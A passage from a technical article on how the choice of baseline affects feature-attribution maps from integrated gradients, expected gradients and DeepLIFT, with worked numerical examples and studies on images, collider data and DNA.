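x²/2 + (1 − x)²/2

which is 0.5 for black and white pixels but only 0.25 for mid-grey. Mid-grey pixels therefore start with half the difference, on average.

The contrast detector's attributions can change a lot with the random draw. If the noise is (0.9, 0.3), the attributions for the input (0, 1) are about 0.56 and 0.44. If it is (0.1, 0.8), they are 0.1 and 0.2. The second pair adds up to only 0.3 because the noise already contains a bright pixel next to a dark one, which gives the baseline a score of 0.7. A large classifier is less likely to detect a goldfinch in random noise, but it can still respond to textures in the noise.

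Xu and colleagues' main objection to noise baselines is that fading a photograph into noise adds bumps and edges that the photograph never had, when an attribution method is supposed to measure what happens as information disappears. They trace spurious features in their map of a starfish to this effect. In another example, a network correctly labelled a container as eggnog, but the map with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container instead of its printed label. The network classified similar containers without a label as water jugs, which suggests that it relied on the label. These few examples come from researchers proposing an alternative, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often.

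*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) separates this effect from the blind pixels by testing twelve baselines with a variant of integrated gradients that has no difference factor. The variant divides each change in the score among the pixels according to their squared gradients, so a baseline can affect the map only through the blends. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, replacing the default baseline of zeros with uniform noise reduced the overlap between the map and the object by 31%, while Gaussian noise reduced it by 76% and blur by 26%. On ResNet101, none of the three changed the overlap by more than about 5%. This suggests that how much noise distorts a map depends heavily on the model, although overlap does not prove accuracy, since a model may rely on the background.

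Goh and colleagues object more generally that an explanation relative to uniform noise is no more meaningful than one relative to a black image, because classifiers are not trained on such noise.

### Gaussian noise around the input

The Gaussian baseline keeps the photograph and adds a random number ε to every pixel value:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ

The Gaussian baseline adds noise to each pixel of the input, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* takes the idea from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The baseline assumes that a missing pixel's value is known to within about σ. It also assumes that the errors in neighbouring pixels are independent, although neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values.

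The difference factor becomes

xᵢ − x′ᵢ = −εᵢ

This difference no longer depends on the pixel's colour or its surroundings, so the blind spots for the baseline colour and for smooth areas both disappear, but the attributions become random. In a model that adds up pixel values with fixed weights, a pixel with a weight of 2 gets an attribution of −0.6 if ε is 0.3, and 0.2 if ε is −0.1. Both the size and the sign change with the random draw, even though the model and the photograph stay the same. The article's maps show absolute values, so the change of sign isn't visible in them.

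With a small σ, the baseline is a slightly grainy copy that the model still recognises, so the attributions explain the tiny difference between two nearly identical scores. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* offers a way to measure this. For each photograph, it searches for the largest σ between 1/256 and 1 at which the average confidence over 10 noisy copies is still at least 95% of the original. The paper's method requires a recognisable image at that point, but a baseline should be unrecognisable, so any σ that passes this check is too small for a baseline.

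The value of σ also means little without its units. Margeloiu and colleagues used σ = 1 for their skin images. If they added the noise after the ImageNet normalisation, σ = 1 is a little under a quarter of the range from black to white, but if they added it before, σ = 1 is the whole range.

Large values of σ push many pixels outside the valid range. With σ = 1, the full width of that range, 62% of draws for a mid-grey pixel land below black or above white. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* truncates the distribution, which is equivalent to drawing again until the value is valid. As σ grows, the truncated Gaussian baseline approaches uniform noise. It is already close at σ = 1, where the density for a mid-grey pixel is only 13% higher at mid-grey than at black or white.

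Many programs would instead clip the values, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Half of the draws for a black pixel are negative, and clipping turns them back into black, so half of the black pixels get no credit. The same happens to white pixels. As σ grows, a clipped baseline approaches static in pure black and white rather than uniform noise.

"Gaussian baseline" can also mean noise that is not centred on the input. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) draws noise from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the training recordings, to preserve the general statistics of brain activity while destroying its patterns over time. This baseline contains nothing of the recording being explained, so it is closer to uniform noise than to a noisy copy of the input.

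### Which baselines change with the input

Haug and colleagues classify baselines in two ways. A baseline is static if every input gets the same one, and dynamic otherwise. It is deterministic if the same input always gets the same baseline, and stochastic otherwise. The table gives their labels and shows whether each baseline is computed from the input's own values.

| Baseline | Static or dynamic | Deterministic or stochastic | Uses the input's values | Pixels that lose credit |
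|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | Static | Deterministic | No | Pixels of that colour |
| Maximum distance | Dynamic | Deterministic | Yes | None lose all of it |
| Blurred | Dynamic | Stochastic | Yes | Pixels that match their surroundings |
| Uniform noise | Dynamic | Stochastic | No | Random pixels |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Dynamic | Stochastic | Yes | Random pixels |

Blurring an image involves no randomness, so by Haug and colleagues' own definition a blurred baseline should be deterministic. They may have labeled it otherwise because, in their experiments on tables, where columns have no natural order, they averaged the blur over 1,000 orderings of the features. Uniform noise counts as dynamic only because each input gets a new draw, so a single noise image reused for every input would be a static baseline.

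Maximum-distance, blurred and input-centred Gaussian baselines change with the input by design, which makes the maps of two inputs harder to compare. Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bridge a score of 0.9 each, and gives their blurred copies 0.1 and 0.7. By completeness, the attributions add up to 0.8 for the dog and 0.2 for the bridge. The bridge's map is fainter because its blurred copy is still recognisable, even though the original photographs score the same. If the software rescales each map to its own maximum, this difference in total attribution is no longer visible.

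Signs are also hard to compare. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, want the sign of an attribution to tell doctors whether a higher value of a feature pushes a patient towards a diagnosis. One of their examples is the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that a model might use to tell healthy people from Alzheimer's patients. Suppose the volume runs from 0 to 1 and the "healthy" score rises by 1 for each unit of volume. With a maximum-distance baseline, a patient with a volume of 0.49 gets an attribution of −0.51, and a patient with a volume of 0.51 gets +0.51, even though their volumes and scores differ by only 0.02. With any fixed baseline, the two attributions would also differ by only 0.02.

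A fixed baseline does not make all maps comparable. Morasso and colleagues note that integrated gradients gives more weight to inputs farther from the baseline, and a snowy field is farther from black than a street at night. But both maps start from the same picture, so a difference between them cannot come from a change of baseline. Reusing the same noise for every photograph makes maps with a Gaussian baseline partly comparable. Without clipping or truncation, the difference factors are then identical for all photographs, but each map still starts from a noisy copy of its own photograph, which has its own score.

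## Does averaging over many baselines remove the problem?

A noise baseline leaves gaps in an attribution map, but the gaps fall in different places with each draw, so averaging the maps from many draws should fill them in. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced expected gradients, a method that also averages over many baselines but usually draws them from the training data.

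### How expected gradients works

Expected gradients is the average of integrated gradients over a distribution D of baselines. Integrated gradients is itself an average over points on a line, so Erion and colleagues combine the two averages into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

E stands for the average over random draws of a baseline x′ from D and a number α between 0 and 1. To estimate it, software repeats three steps k times and averages the results:

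1. Draw a baseline x′ and a value of α.
2. Blend the baseline with the input to get x′ + α(x − x′), and compute the gradient of the score there.
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by its difference factor, xᵢ − x′ᵢ.

Using training samples as baselines assumes that a missing feature could have had any of the values it has in the training data. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* justifies this with the usual supervised learning assumption that training data and new data come from the same distribution. If they do, the training set provides plausible values for the missing feature, and nobody has to decide whether black or grey should represent its absence.

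The blends are still unusual inputs. An image halfway between a photograph of a goldfinch and one of a bridge looks like a double exposure, which a classifier is unlikely to have seen in training. Sarpong and Commey point out that a path from a realistic baseline can stay among inputs that resemble the training data, where the model's output is more meaningful. But that requires the blends to be realistic too, and blends of unrelated photographs usually aren't.

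Completeness also changes. The attributions now add up to the score at the input minus the average score over the baselines:

Σᵢ EGᵢ(x) = f(x) − E[f(x′)]

The model's average score over baselines drawn from the training set can be far from zero. If half of the patients in a training set are ill, and a model classifies every patient correctly with near certainty, the average score for "ill" is about 0.5. The attributions for an ill patient with a score of 1 then add up to only about 0.5. In a dataset with 1,000 equally common classes, the average probability of any one class is about 0.001, so the attributions add up to almost the full score.

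### Why it converges more slowly

Ordinary integrated gradients uses evenly spaced points on the line between one baseline and the input, while expected gradients uses random draws. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of estimate. For smooth models, the error of an evenly spaced sum shrinks as 1/m, where m is the number of steps, so doubling the steps halves the error. The error of a random average shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

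The contrast detector from the earlier sections scores how much brighter the second of two pixels is than the first. For the input (0, 1), averaging over 100 baselines drawn from uniform noise leaves a typical error of about 7% in each pixel's attribution. Reducing the error to 1% takes about 5,400 draws.

Using a new baseline for every gradient is still better than computing a full integral for each baseline. With 500 gradients for the contrast detector, using 500 baselines with one random blend each gives a typical error of about 3%, compared with about 17% for ten baselines with 50 blends each. The error is larger with ten baselines because ten noise images are too few to represent the distribution.

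Erion and colleagues needed this saving in computation because they used attributions during training, penalising a network when its attribution maps had unwanted properties such as roughness. A single draw per image was enough, since the errors averaged out over many training steps. A map meant for viewing needs more draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 for the maps they show of small images, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 for ImageNet photographs.

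### Averaging maps is different from averaging images

"Averaged baseline" can mean computing a map for each baseline and averaging the maps, as expected gradients does, or averaging the baselines into a single image and running integrated gradients once. The two methods generally produce different maps.

If the contrast detector's input is (0, 1) and the baselines are two training samples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the averaged attribution map is (0.25, 0.25). The first sample gives each pixel an attribution of 0.5, and the second gives each pixel 0 because it is identical to the input. Using the mean of the two samples, a uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5), as a single baseline instead gives the map (0.5, 0.5).

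Completeness explains the gap. The two samples score 0 and 1, which average to 0.5, so the averaged map must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The grey image scores 0 because averaging the samples removed the contrast that the model detects in one of them, so the map with that baseline adds up to 1.

A mean image takes less computation and involves no randomness, but it may not resemble anything in the data. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that the mean state of a physical system may be a state the system never reaches, which is common when there are many variables. Similarly, the mean of many photographs is a brownish blur. For some data, the mean is still clearly a better baseline than zeros. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses the mean of 100 training examples as a single baseline for features extracted from a neural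 network's activations. About 87% of those features' values are zero, so a baseline of zeros would give most of them no credit.

### Does averaging cure the blind spot?

A linear model gives a clear answer. Its gradient for feature i is a constant weight wᵢ, so integrated gradients with the baseline x′ gives wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Averaging over baselines replaces x′ᵢ with its mean μᵢ:

EGᵢ(x) = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

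A single baseline equal to the mean image would give exactly the same map, so averaging moves the blind spot to the mean of the distribution rather than removing it.

| Baselines averaged over | Mean baseline value | Pixels with no credit in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | Mid-grey pixels |
| Training samples | The average training value at that position | Pixels equal to that average |
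| Gaussian noise around the input, before clipping | The pixel's own value | All pixels |

Averaging over uniform noise would let the killer whale's black skin receive credit, but a grey elephant could then disappear from the attribution map instead. Averaging over training samples also creates a blind spot, but one that is often easier to defend. A blood sugar of 0 gets a large difference factor, while an average blood sugar gets no credit, which makes sense if the question is how a patient differs from the typical one.

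Neural networks are not linear, and this weakens the blind spot. Write ḡᵢ for the average gradient of feature i along the line from a particular baseline to the input. The expected attribution then splits into two parts:

EGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − μᵢ) × E[ḡᵢ] − Cov(x′ᵢ, ḡᵢ)

The covariance, Cov, measures whether the average gradient tends to rise or fall as the feature's baseline value increases. In a linear model the gradient never changes, so the covariance is 0. In other models the covariance can be nonzero, which can give credit to a feature even when its value equals the baseline mean.

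Suppose a model's risk score is the squared distance of blood sugar from 5, and the training set has two patients, with values of 4 and 6. A new patient has a value of 5. With the mean patient as the baseline, the new patient's attribution is 0, since the two have the same blood sugar. With expected gradients it is −1, because both training patients have a risk score of 1 and the new patient's is 0. Averaging over the training patients therefore shows that an ordinary blood sugar makes the new patient safer than them, which can't be seen from a comparison with the mean patient.

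The contrast detector shows how small the correction can be. With the input (0, 1) and uniform noise, each pixel gets 5/12, or about 0.42. The total is 5/6 instead of 1 because the noise images have an average score of 1/6. If the object changes from black to mid-grey, the input becomes (0.5, 1). Both pixels still matter equally, in the sense that their gradients are −1 and +1, but the object gets about −0.04 and the background about 0.37. The object's attribution is no longer exactly 0, but a reader of the map would probably still overlook the object.

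In a large image model, the correction is probably smaller still when the baselines are independent noise. One noisy pixel among tens of thousands has little effect on the gradients, so its covariance with them should be close to 0. When the baselines are training photographs, however, neighbouring pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so a bright pixel is usually part of a bright region, which can change the gradients considerably.

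Some zeros remain no matter how many baselines are averaged. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black in every training image, so a black corner pixel has a difference factor of 0 for every baseline drawn from those images.

### Gaussian noise and SmoothGrad

Averaging is least suited to baselines made by adding Gaussian noise to the input. For each pixel, the difference factor (input minus baseline) is −ε, where ε is the added noise, and it averages to 0. In a linear model, every attribution therefore shrinks towards 0 as the number of baselines, k, grows.

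In practice, the map would still contain noise. After 500 draws with a noise level of σ, a typical attribution in a linear model is about 0.045 × σ times the pixel's weight, with a random sign. If the software takes absolute values and rescales the map to its maximum, the noise looks like a speckled picture of the weights. More draws would make the attributions smaller, but the rescaled picture would look much the same.

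Clipping the noisy baselines to the valid range changes their average. With σ = 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, a black pixel's clipped baseline has a mean of about 0.08, so in a linear model the pixel's average attribution is about −0.08 times its weight. A mid-grey pixel's average attribution is 0 because clipping affects both sides equally. After many draws, any remaining attribution in a linear model comes from how close a pixel is to black or white.

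In a nonlinear model, the unclipped average depends on how the gradient changes around the input, rather than on the gradient itself. For f(x) = x², the attribution is −σ² at every x, whether the slope there is zero or steep. A classifier's score usually falls under heavy noise, so its averaged map is not blank, but it shows the model's sensitivity to noise.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that this version of expected gradients resembles SmoothGrad, which also averages over noisy copies. In the variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy input, each draw contributes

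(xᵢ + εᵢ) × ∂f(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

while each draw of expected gradients contributes

−εᵢ × ∂f(x + (1 − α)ε)/∂xᵢ

SmoothGrad takes the gradient at the noisy copy, whereas expected gradients takes it at a random point between the copy and the original. The multipliers also differ, so in a linear model SmoothGrad averages to wᵢxᵢ and expected gradients averages to 0. Goh and colleagues built a method between the two, SmoothTaylor, which takes the gradient at the noisy copy but multiplies it by the noise alone.

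The article uses the connection to offer an untested conjecture about why SmoothGrad's maps look smooth. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar values, so a network can rely on only one pixel from a group. Independent noise makes the pixels in the group less alike, so the method then has to assess each one separately, which may spread the credit more evenly over an object.

Goh and colleagues offer a different explanation. The gradients of deep networks fluctuate sharply and almost randomly from one input to the next, and averaging cancels the fluctuations. A ReLU network divides its input space into small regions, each with a constant gradient, so the noise added to the input must be strong enough to reach many regions. On DenseNet121, with 100 draws, their roughness index for SmoothTaylor fell from 1.79 at a noise level of 0.0001 to 1.23 at 0.5.

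Their results for different numbers of draws suggest that averaging is at least part of the cause. At a noise level of 0.5, the index fell from 1.55 with 10 draws to 1.16 with 200. For integrated gradients with uniform noise, it fell from 1.62 with one baseline to 1.39 with 20. The pixels are independent in every draw, so independence alone cannot explain why more draws make the maps smoother. Independence could still contribute, and these experiments can't rule that out because none compared independent noise with noise in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

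Smoother maps are not necessarily more accurate. Using 20 uniform baselines instead of one improved the roughness index by 14% on DenseNet121, but a test that replaced the highest-ranked regions with noise gave nearly the same result for both.

### Evidence from a particle-physics model

Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with integrated gradients on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 measures of whether a method finds the important features. Expected gradients did better on 17. Most of the margins were small, such as 3.73 against 3.67, and the measures overlap, so the reported p-value of 0.00007 overstates the evidence.

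In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) tested averaging on a more realistic problem. They simulated about a million collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and trained a small network to pick out those that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks. The other collisions, called background events, came from ten known processes that leave similar particles behind. The inputs were measurements such as momenta, masses and angles.

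A vector of zeros makes little sense as a baseline for collider data, because some of the measurements cannot be zero and an angle of zero is a specific direction. A single background event has the usual problem with single baselines. If its total momentum happens to be high, the map will give too little credit to high momentum in the signal. Bardhan and colleagues therefore sampled about 20 events from each background process, 200 in all, and averaged the maps. In a second version, they weighted the maps by how often each process occurs in the collider.

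They computed attributions for 5,000 signal events and averaged them into one feature ranking for each baseline. They retrained the network on only the top k features in each ranking and measured its accuracy and its signal sensitivity, which indicates how clearly a search would detect the new particles above the background. Both background baselines beat the zero vector on both measures until k reached about 15. Performance levelled off at about 12 features, and the weighted background baseline was slightly better than the unweighted one.

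The rankings also differed in ways that physicists could check. The total transverse momentum came first with every baseline, as expected for heavy particles. But with the zero vector, the lepton's momentum and the missing energy fell outside the top five, although both tend to be high in signal events. The masses of individual jets ranked highly, even though they barely separate signal from background. They also ranked highly with the unweighted average, but much lower with the weighted average.

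Retraining measures whether the chosen features are useful for the task, which is not quite the same as whether the original network used them. If a network relied on a poor feature, an accurate map would do badly on this test. Bardhan and colleagues also tried an ablation test, but found no clear pattern because many features contained overlapping information. They did not compare the averaged maps with maps that used a single background event or the mean event as the baseline. Their experiment is good evidence that background events are a better baseline than zeros for this network, but it does not show how much of the gain came from averaging.

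### Choosing the distribution and the samples

Expected gradients replaces the choice of a baseline with the choice of a distribution of baselines, and that choice determines what the attributions explain. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) gives an example from banking, where analysts want to know why a forecast changed between two runs. Using the first run as the only baseline explains that change. Averaging over a wider range of plausible runs instead explains the gap between the new forecast and an average forecast, which may not interest the analysts.

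The same issue arises with medical models. Geiger and colleagues compare two versions of expected gradients. One uses 50 random training samples as baselines, and the other uses altered versions of the patient's own recording, so its baseline distribution differs for each patient.

The method used to reduce a dataset can also change which result is estimated. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines SHAP, a related method that fills in absent features with values from background data. A random subset of the training data estimates the result for the full set, but replacing the data with a few cluster centres, a common shortcut, estimates the result for a different distribution and so need not approach the same answer.

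Choosing the samples more carefully can reduce random error without changing the map being estimated. In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) note that an unlucky random sample can change the feature ranking. They use an algorithm called kernel thinning to pick a small subset whose distribution closely matches the whole dataset. Compared with random subsets of the same size, this reduced the error of expected gradients by 35% on MNIST, 40% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and 21% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Random sampling needed two to three times as many samples to do as well. Error here means distance from the map that a much larger sample would give, so the method reduces the computation needed for expected gradients but doesn't test whether the dataset is a sensible baseline.

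Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, instead give some baselines more weight than others. For each photograph, they compute a map from every baseline, then count how many top-ranked pixels they must mask to halve the score. Baselines whose maps require fewer masked pixels get more weight. Across seven image classifiers, the weighted maps overlapped with the object more than equally weighted ones did (an average score of 0.455 against 0.407). They also did better on a deletion test, by 27% on average, but the weights come from a very similar masking test, so some gain is unsurprising. The method took 5.7 times as long.

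Tran and colleagues call the equally weighted method expected gradients, but both versions averaged over six images instead of training samples. The six were black, white, two flat colours taken from the photograph and two draws of uniform noise. A person still has to choose these candidates, and weighting can only give the better ones more influence. For a linear model, weighting moves the blind spot to the weighted mean of the six.

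Kamalov and colleagues draw their baselines from the line between one starting baseline and the input. They prove that averaging over these baselines is equivalent to running integrated gradients once with more weight on the gradients near the input, which avoids the extra computation of random sampling. But the formula still multiplies by the difference between the input and the starting baseline, so if that baseline is black, black pixels still get an attribution of exactly 0.

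The extra weight also goes to the part of the line where networks tend to be saturated. In the one-input example, where the score rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and then stays flat, the attribution falls from 1 to 0.25. Kamalov and colleagues also show that when the baselines are spread evenly along the line, random noise in the gradients causes a third as much variance in the attributions as in ordinary integrated gradients. For a linear model, however, spreading the baselines this way also halves the attributions, so the noise is about 15% larger relative to the attribution.

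## How does the reference input shape DeepLIFT scores?

DeepLIFT runs the network only on the input and the reference (its name for the baseline), not on the blends of the two that integrated gradients uses. It compares the two runs at every neuron, so the reference affects every layer of the calculation, not only the difference factor at the end.

### Passing differences back through the network

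Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on the reference and record the activation (the output value) of every neuron. They then do the same for the real input and compute each neuron's difference, Δt = t − t′, where t is its activation on the input and t′ is its activation on the reference.

They then divide each neuron's difference among the neurons or features xᵢ that feed into it. Write C(xᵢ → t) for the part of Δt that xᵢ receives. The parts must add up to the whole:

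Σᵢ C(xᵢ → t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. For the input features and the final score, it is the same as completeness.

To carry credit through several layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference:

m(x → t) = C(x → t)/Δx

It plays the role of a gradient, but it covers the whole step from the reference to the input instead of a tiny change. If x affects z through several neurons yⱼ, the multipliers combine as gradients do:

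m(x → z) = Σⱼ m(x → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z)

One backward pass therefore gives a multiplier for every input feature, and multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ gives the feature's attribution.

The multipliers for single steps come from simple rules. The Linear rule covers weighted sums, y = b + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ. Feature i contributes wᵢΔxᵢ, so its multiplier is its weight, and the constant b cancels out. The Rescale rule covers functions of one number, such as ReLU. If h goes in and y comes out, the multiplier is

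m(h → y) = Δy/Δh = (y − y′)/(h − h′)

When Δh is close to 0, the gradient takes the place of this ratio, which avoids dividing by a tiny number.

The values h′ and y′ come from the reference, so changing the reference changes the multiplier. The saturated model from the first section, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), shows this at x = 2. With a reference of 0, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 1/2. The attribution of x is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the exact answer and takes only two runs of the model. With a reference of 1, the ReLU's output is 0 in both runs, so the multiplier and the attribution are 0.

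### The contrast detector under the Rescale rule

The contrast detector computes h = x₂ − x₁ and then ReLU(h). For the input (0, 1), both h and the score are 1. The table shows the attributions for four references.

| Reference | h at the reference | Multiplier at the ReLU | Dark object, x₁ | Bright background, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | 0 × (−1) × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
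| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | −1 × (−1) × 1 = 1 | 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1/1 = 1 | −0.5 × (−1) × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Maximum distance (1, 0) | −1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | −1 × (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

Integrated gradients gave the same attributions in all four cases. h moves at a constant rate from h′ to its final value along the straight line from the reference to the input. The average slope of the ReLU over that range is the change in its output divided by the change in h, which is the Rescale multiplier. Integrated gradients and Rescale therefore agree for any network with one layer of ReLUs followed by a weighted sum.

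They can disagree when one ReLU feeds into another. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 1)

with the input (2, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The score rises from 0 to 1. At each ReLU, the incoming number goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so both multipliers are 1/2. The first feature passes through both ReLUs and gets 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The second passes through only the outer one and gets 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

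Integrated gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. The score changes only over the last third of the line, where both ReLUs are on, so each feature's average gradient is 1/3. DeepLIFT multiplies the two average slopes without accounting for how much the ReLUs' active ranges overlap.

As a result, DeepLIFT's answer depends on how the network is built. The same function can also take the form

ReLU(x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2 − ReLU(x₂ − 1))

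This network gives the same score as the other one for every input, but the Rescale rule now assigns 2/3 and 1/3. Integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both networks because it uses only the gradients of the function they both compute.

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* reports that earlier regression studies found almost identical results from integrated gradients and SHAP-based methods when both used the same baseline.

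### When positive and negative differences cancel

Shrikumar and colleagues found a weakness in the Rescale rule when some inputs raise a neuron's activation and others lower it. Their example is a network that computes the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). With a reference of zeros, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller number, even though the output depends on both numbers.

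Their RevealCancel rule treats the upward part of a neuron's difference, Δh⁺, separately from the downward part, Δh⁻. For a function f with reference input h′, the upward part receives

Δy⁺ = ½[f(h′ + Δh⁺) − f(h′)] + ½[f(h′ + Δh⁻ + Δh⁺) − f(h′ + Δh⁻)]

This is the average of two effects: adding the upward part before the downward part, and adding it after. Swapping the plus and minus signs gives the formula for Δy⁻. In the smaller-number example, each input now gets half the credit.

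The reference also determines whether the Rescale and RevealCancel rules give different scores. If the contrast detector's object is mid-grey, for example, the input is (0.5, 1). With a black reference, the background raises h by 1 and the object lowers it by 0.5. Rescale gives the object −0.5 and the background 1. RevealCancel gives them −0.25 and 0.75, because the object lowers the score by 0.5 if the background is already bright but has no effect if the background is still black, and the rule averages the two cases. With a white reference, only the object differs from the reference, so both rules give (0.5, 0).

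Under all of these rules, an input feature that equals its reference gets no credit, because its attribution is a multiplier times a difference of 0. This includes RevealCancel, since the positive and negative parts of that difference are both 0. A hidden neuron can also equal its reference activation when large upward and downward changes cancel, but Shrikumar and colleagues set its multipliers so that credit can still pass to the input features that feed into it.

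### References for DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero reference for MNIST digits because the images have a black background. DNA has no such background. A network that takes DNA as input usually receives four numbers for each position, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. Four zeros would mean that the position holds no letter.

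Two alternative references were tried. The first puts the background frequencies of the DNA letters at every position (0.3 for A and T, 0.2 for C and G). The second uses several shuffled copies of the sequence as references and averages the resulting scores. Shuffling breaks up motifs, the short patterns where proteins bind to regulate genes. Researchers usually use a dinucleotide shuffle, which preserves how often each pair of neighbouring letters occurs.

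Suppose a position holds an A. The table shows its difference from each reference and the total credit it would receive in a linear model under each of two sets of weights.

| Reference at this position | Difference (A, C, G, T) | Credit with weights (3, 1, 1, 1) | Credit with weights (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Background frequencies | (0.7, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3) | 1.4 | 0 |
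| Shuffled copy with G here | (1, 0, −1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffled copy with A here | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The position in the last column cannot change the output, because every real sequence has one of the four letters there and all four have the same effect. With a reference of zeros, the position still gets a score of 2, because the reference has no letter there.

With the frequency reference, the absent letters also receive credit. For the weights (3, 1, 1, 1), the A channel receives 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 and the other three receive −0.7 in total. A map that showed only the A channel would overstate the effect of the A. Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, therefore advise adding up the contributions from all four channels and assigning the sum to the letter present. This leaves the total over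 the sequence unchanged.

The same software often computes hypothetical scores, which estimate what each absent letter would receive if it were present. These do not belong in the completeness check. In tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, part of the documentation for a DNA analysis toolkit, including them produced apparent errors of 2.3 to 3.8 on a real model, compared with around 0.0000001 without them.

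Zeros can be a better reference than the table suggests if the first layer's weights are normalised. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced an early version of DeepLIFT, used zeros for DNA only after normalising these weights. An input of zeros then produces the average activation over the four letters. In the linear example, normalising subtracts the mean weight of 1.5 from each weight and adds it to the constant, which changes the weights from (3, 1, 1, 1) to (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5). The output for every real sequence stays the same, but the A now receives 1.5, as it would with a reference of 0.25 in every channel.

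### What shuffling does to the scores

A letter that is unchanged in a shuffled reference gets no credit from that reference. With the background frequencies above, this happens at about 26% of positions. In tangermeme's *Tutorial A3*, which uses a sequence with two copies of a known motif, some letters inside a motif score exactly zero when there is only one shuffled reference. As the number of references grows from 1 to 50, the scores of the two motif copies become more alike, and each additional shuffle changes the scores less.

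In a linear model, averaging scores over shuffled baselines is the same as using the mean of those baselines, which is a reference containing the sequence's own letter frequencies. Any advantage of shuffling over this reference must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network. One likely source is that shuffled copies contain whole letters, as the training data does, instead of fractions of letters.

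Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022), in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models*, measured how well attributions recover motifs with different references. They shuffled real 400-letter DNA sequences and put the motifs they had detected back in their original places. They did this for five cell types and trained two kinds of network on each. They then ranked positions by the absolute value of their attribution and tested whether positions inside motifs ranked above the others.

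Using several shuffled references consistently worked better than using zeros or background frequencies, and the gains tapered off after 20 shuffles. The choice of reference also mattered more than the choice between the Rescale rule everywhere and RevealCancel in the later layers.

The design gives shuffled references an advantage, though, because Prakash and colleagues also built the background of their test sequences by shuffling. The 2017 DeepLIFT experiments have a similar limitation because their simulated background was sampled from the same letter frequencies that the reference contained. Real DNA between known motifs may hold other signals. An accurate map would also score poorly if the network had ignored an inserted motif.

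Integrated gradients sometimes did worse in this test than multiplying the gradient by the input, and increasing its steps from 10 to 20 made almost no difference. Prakash and colleagues suspect the problem is that it runs the network on blends of the reference and the original sequence. Even when the reference is a real sequence, a position in a blend can be part one letter and part another. They found that the logit could move away from its final value as a shuffled sequence was gradually turned into the original. DeepLIFT with shuffled references never runs the network on blends.

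### More recent evidence from genetics

*A transparent and generalizable deep-learning framework for genomic ancestry prediction* (Rochefort-Boulanger, Scicluna and colleagues, 2026) compares seven DeepLIFT baselines on a different kind of genetic data. The networks predict which of 24 populations a person belongs to from about 230,000 positions where people's DNA commonly differs. Before normalisation, each input value is 0, 1 or 2, the number of the person's two copies that differ from the standard human reference genome at that position.

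One test scrambled positions from the highest attribution to the lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area means that accuracy fell faster, which suggests that the map gave high attribution to positions the network needed. A second test scrambled positions in the opposite order, replacing the values with those of a genetically similar person, and in this test a larger area is better.

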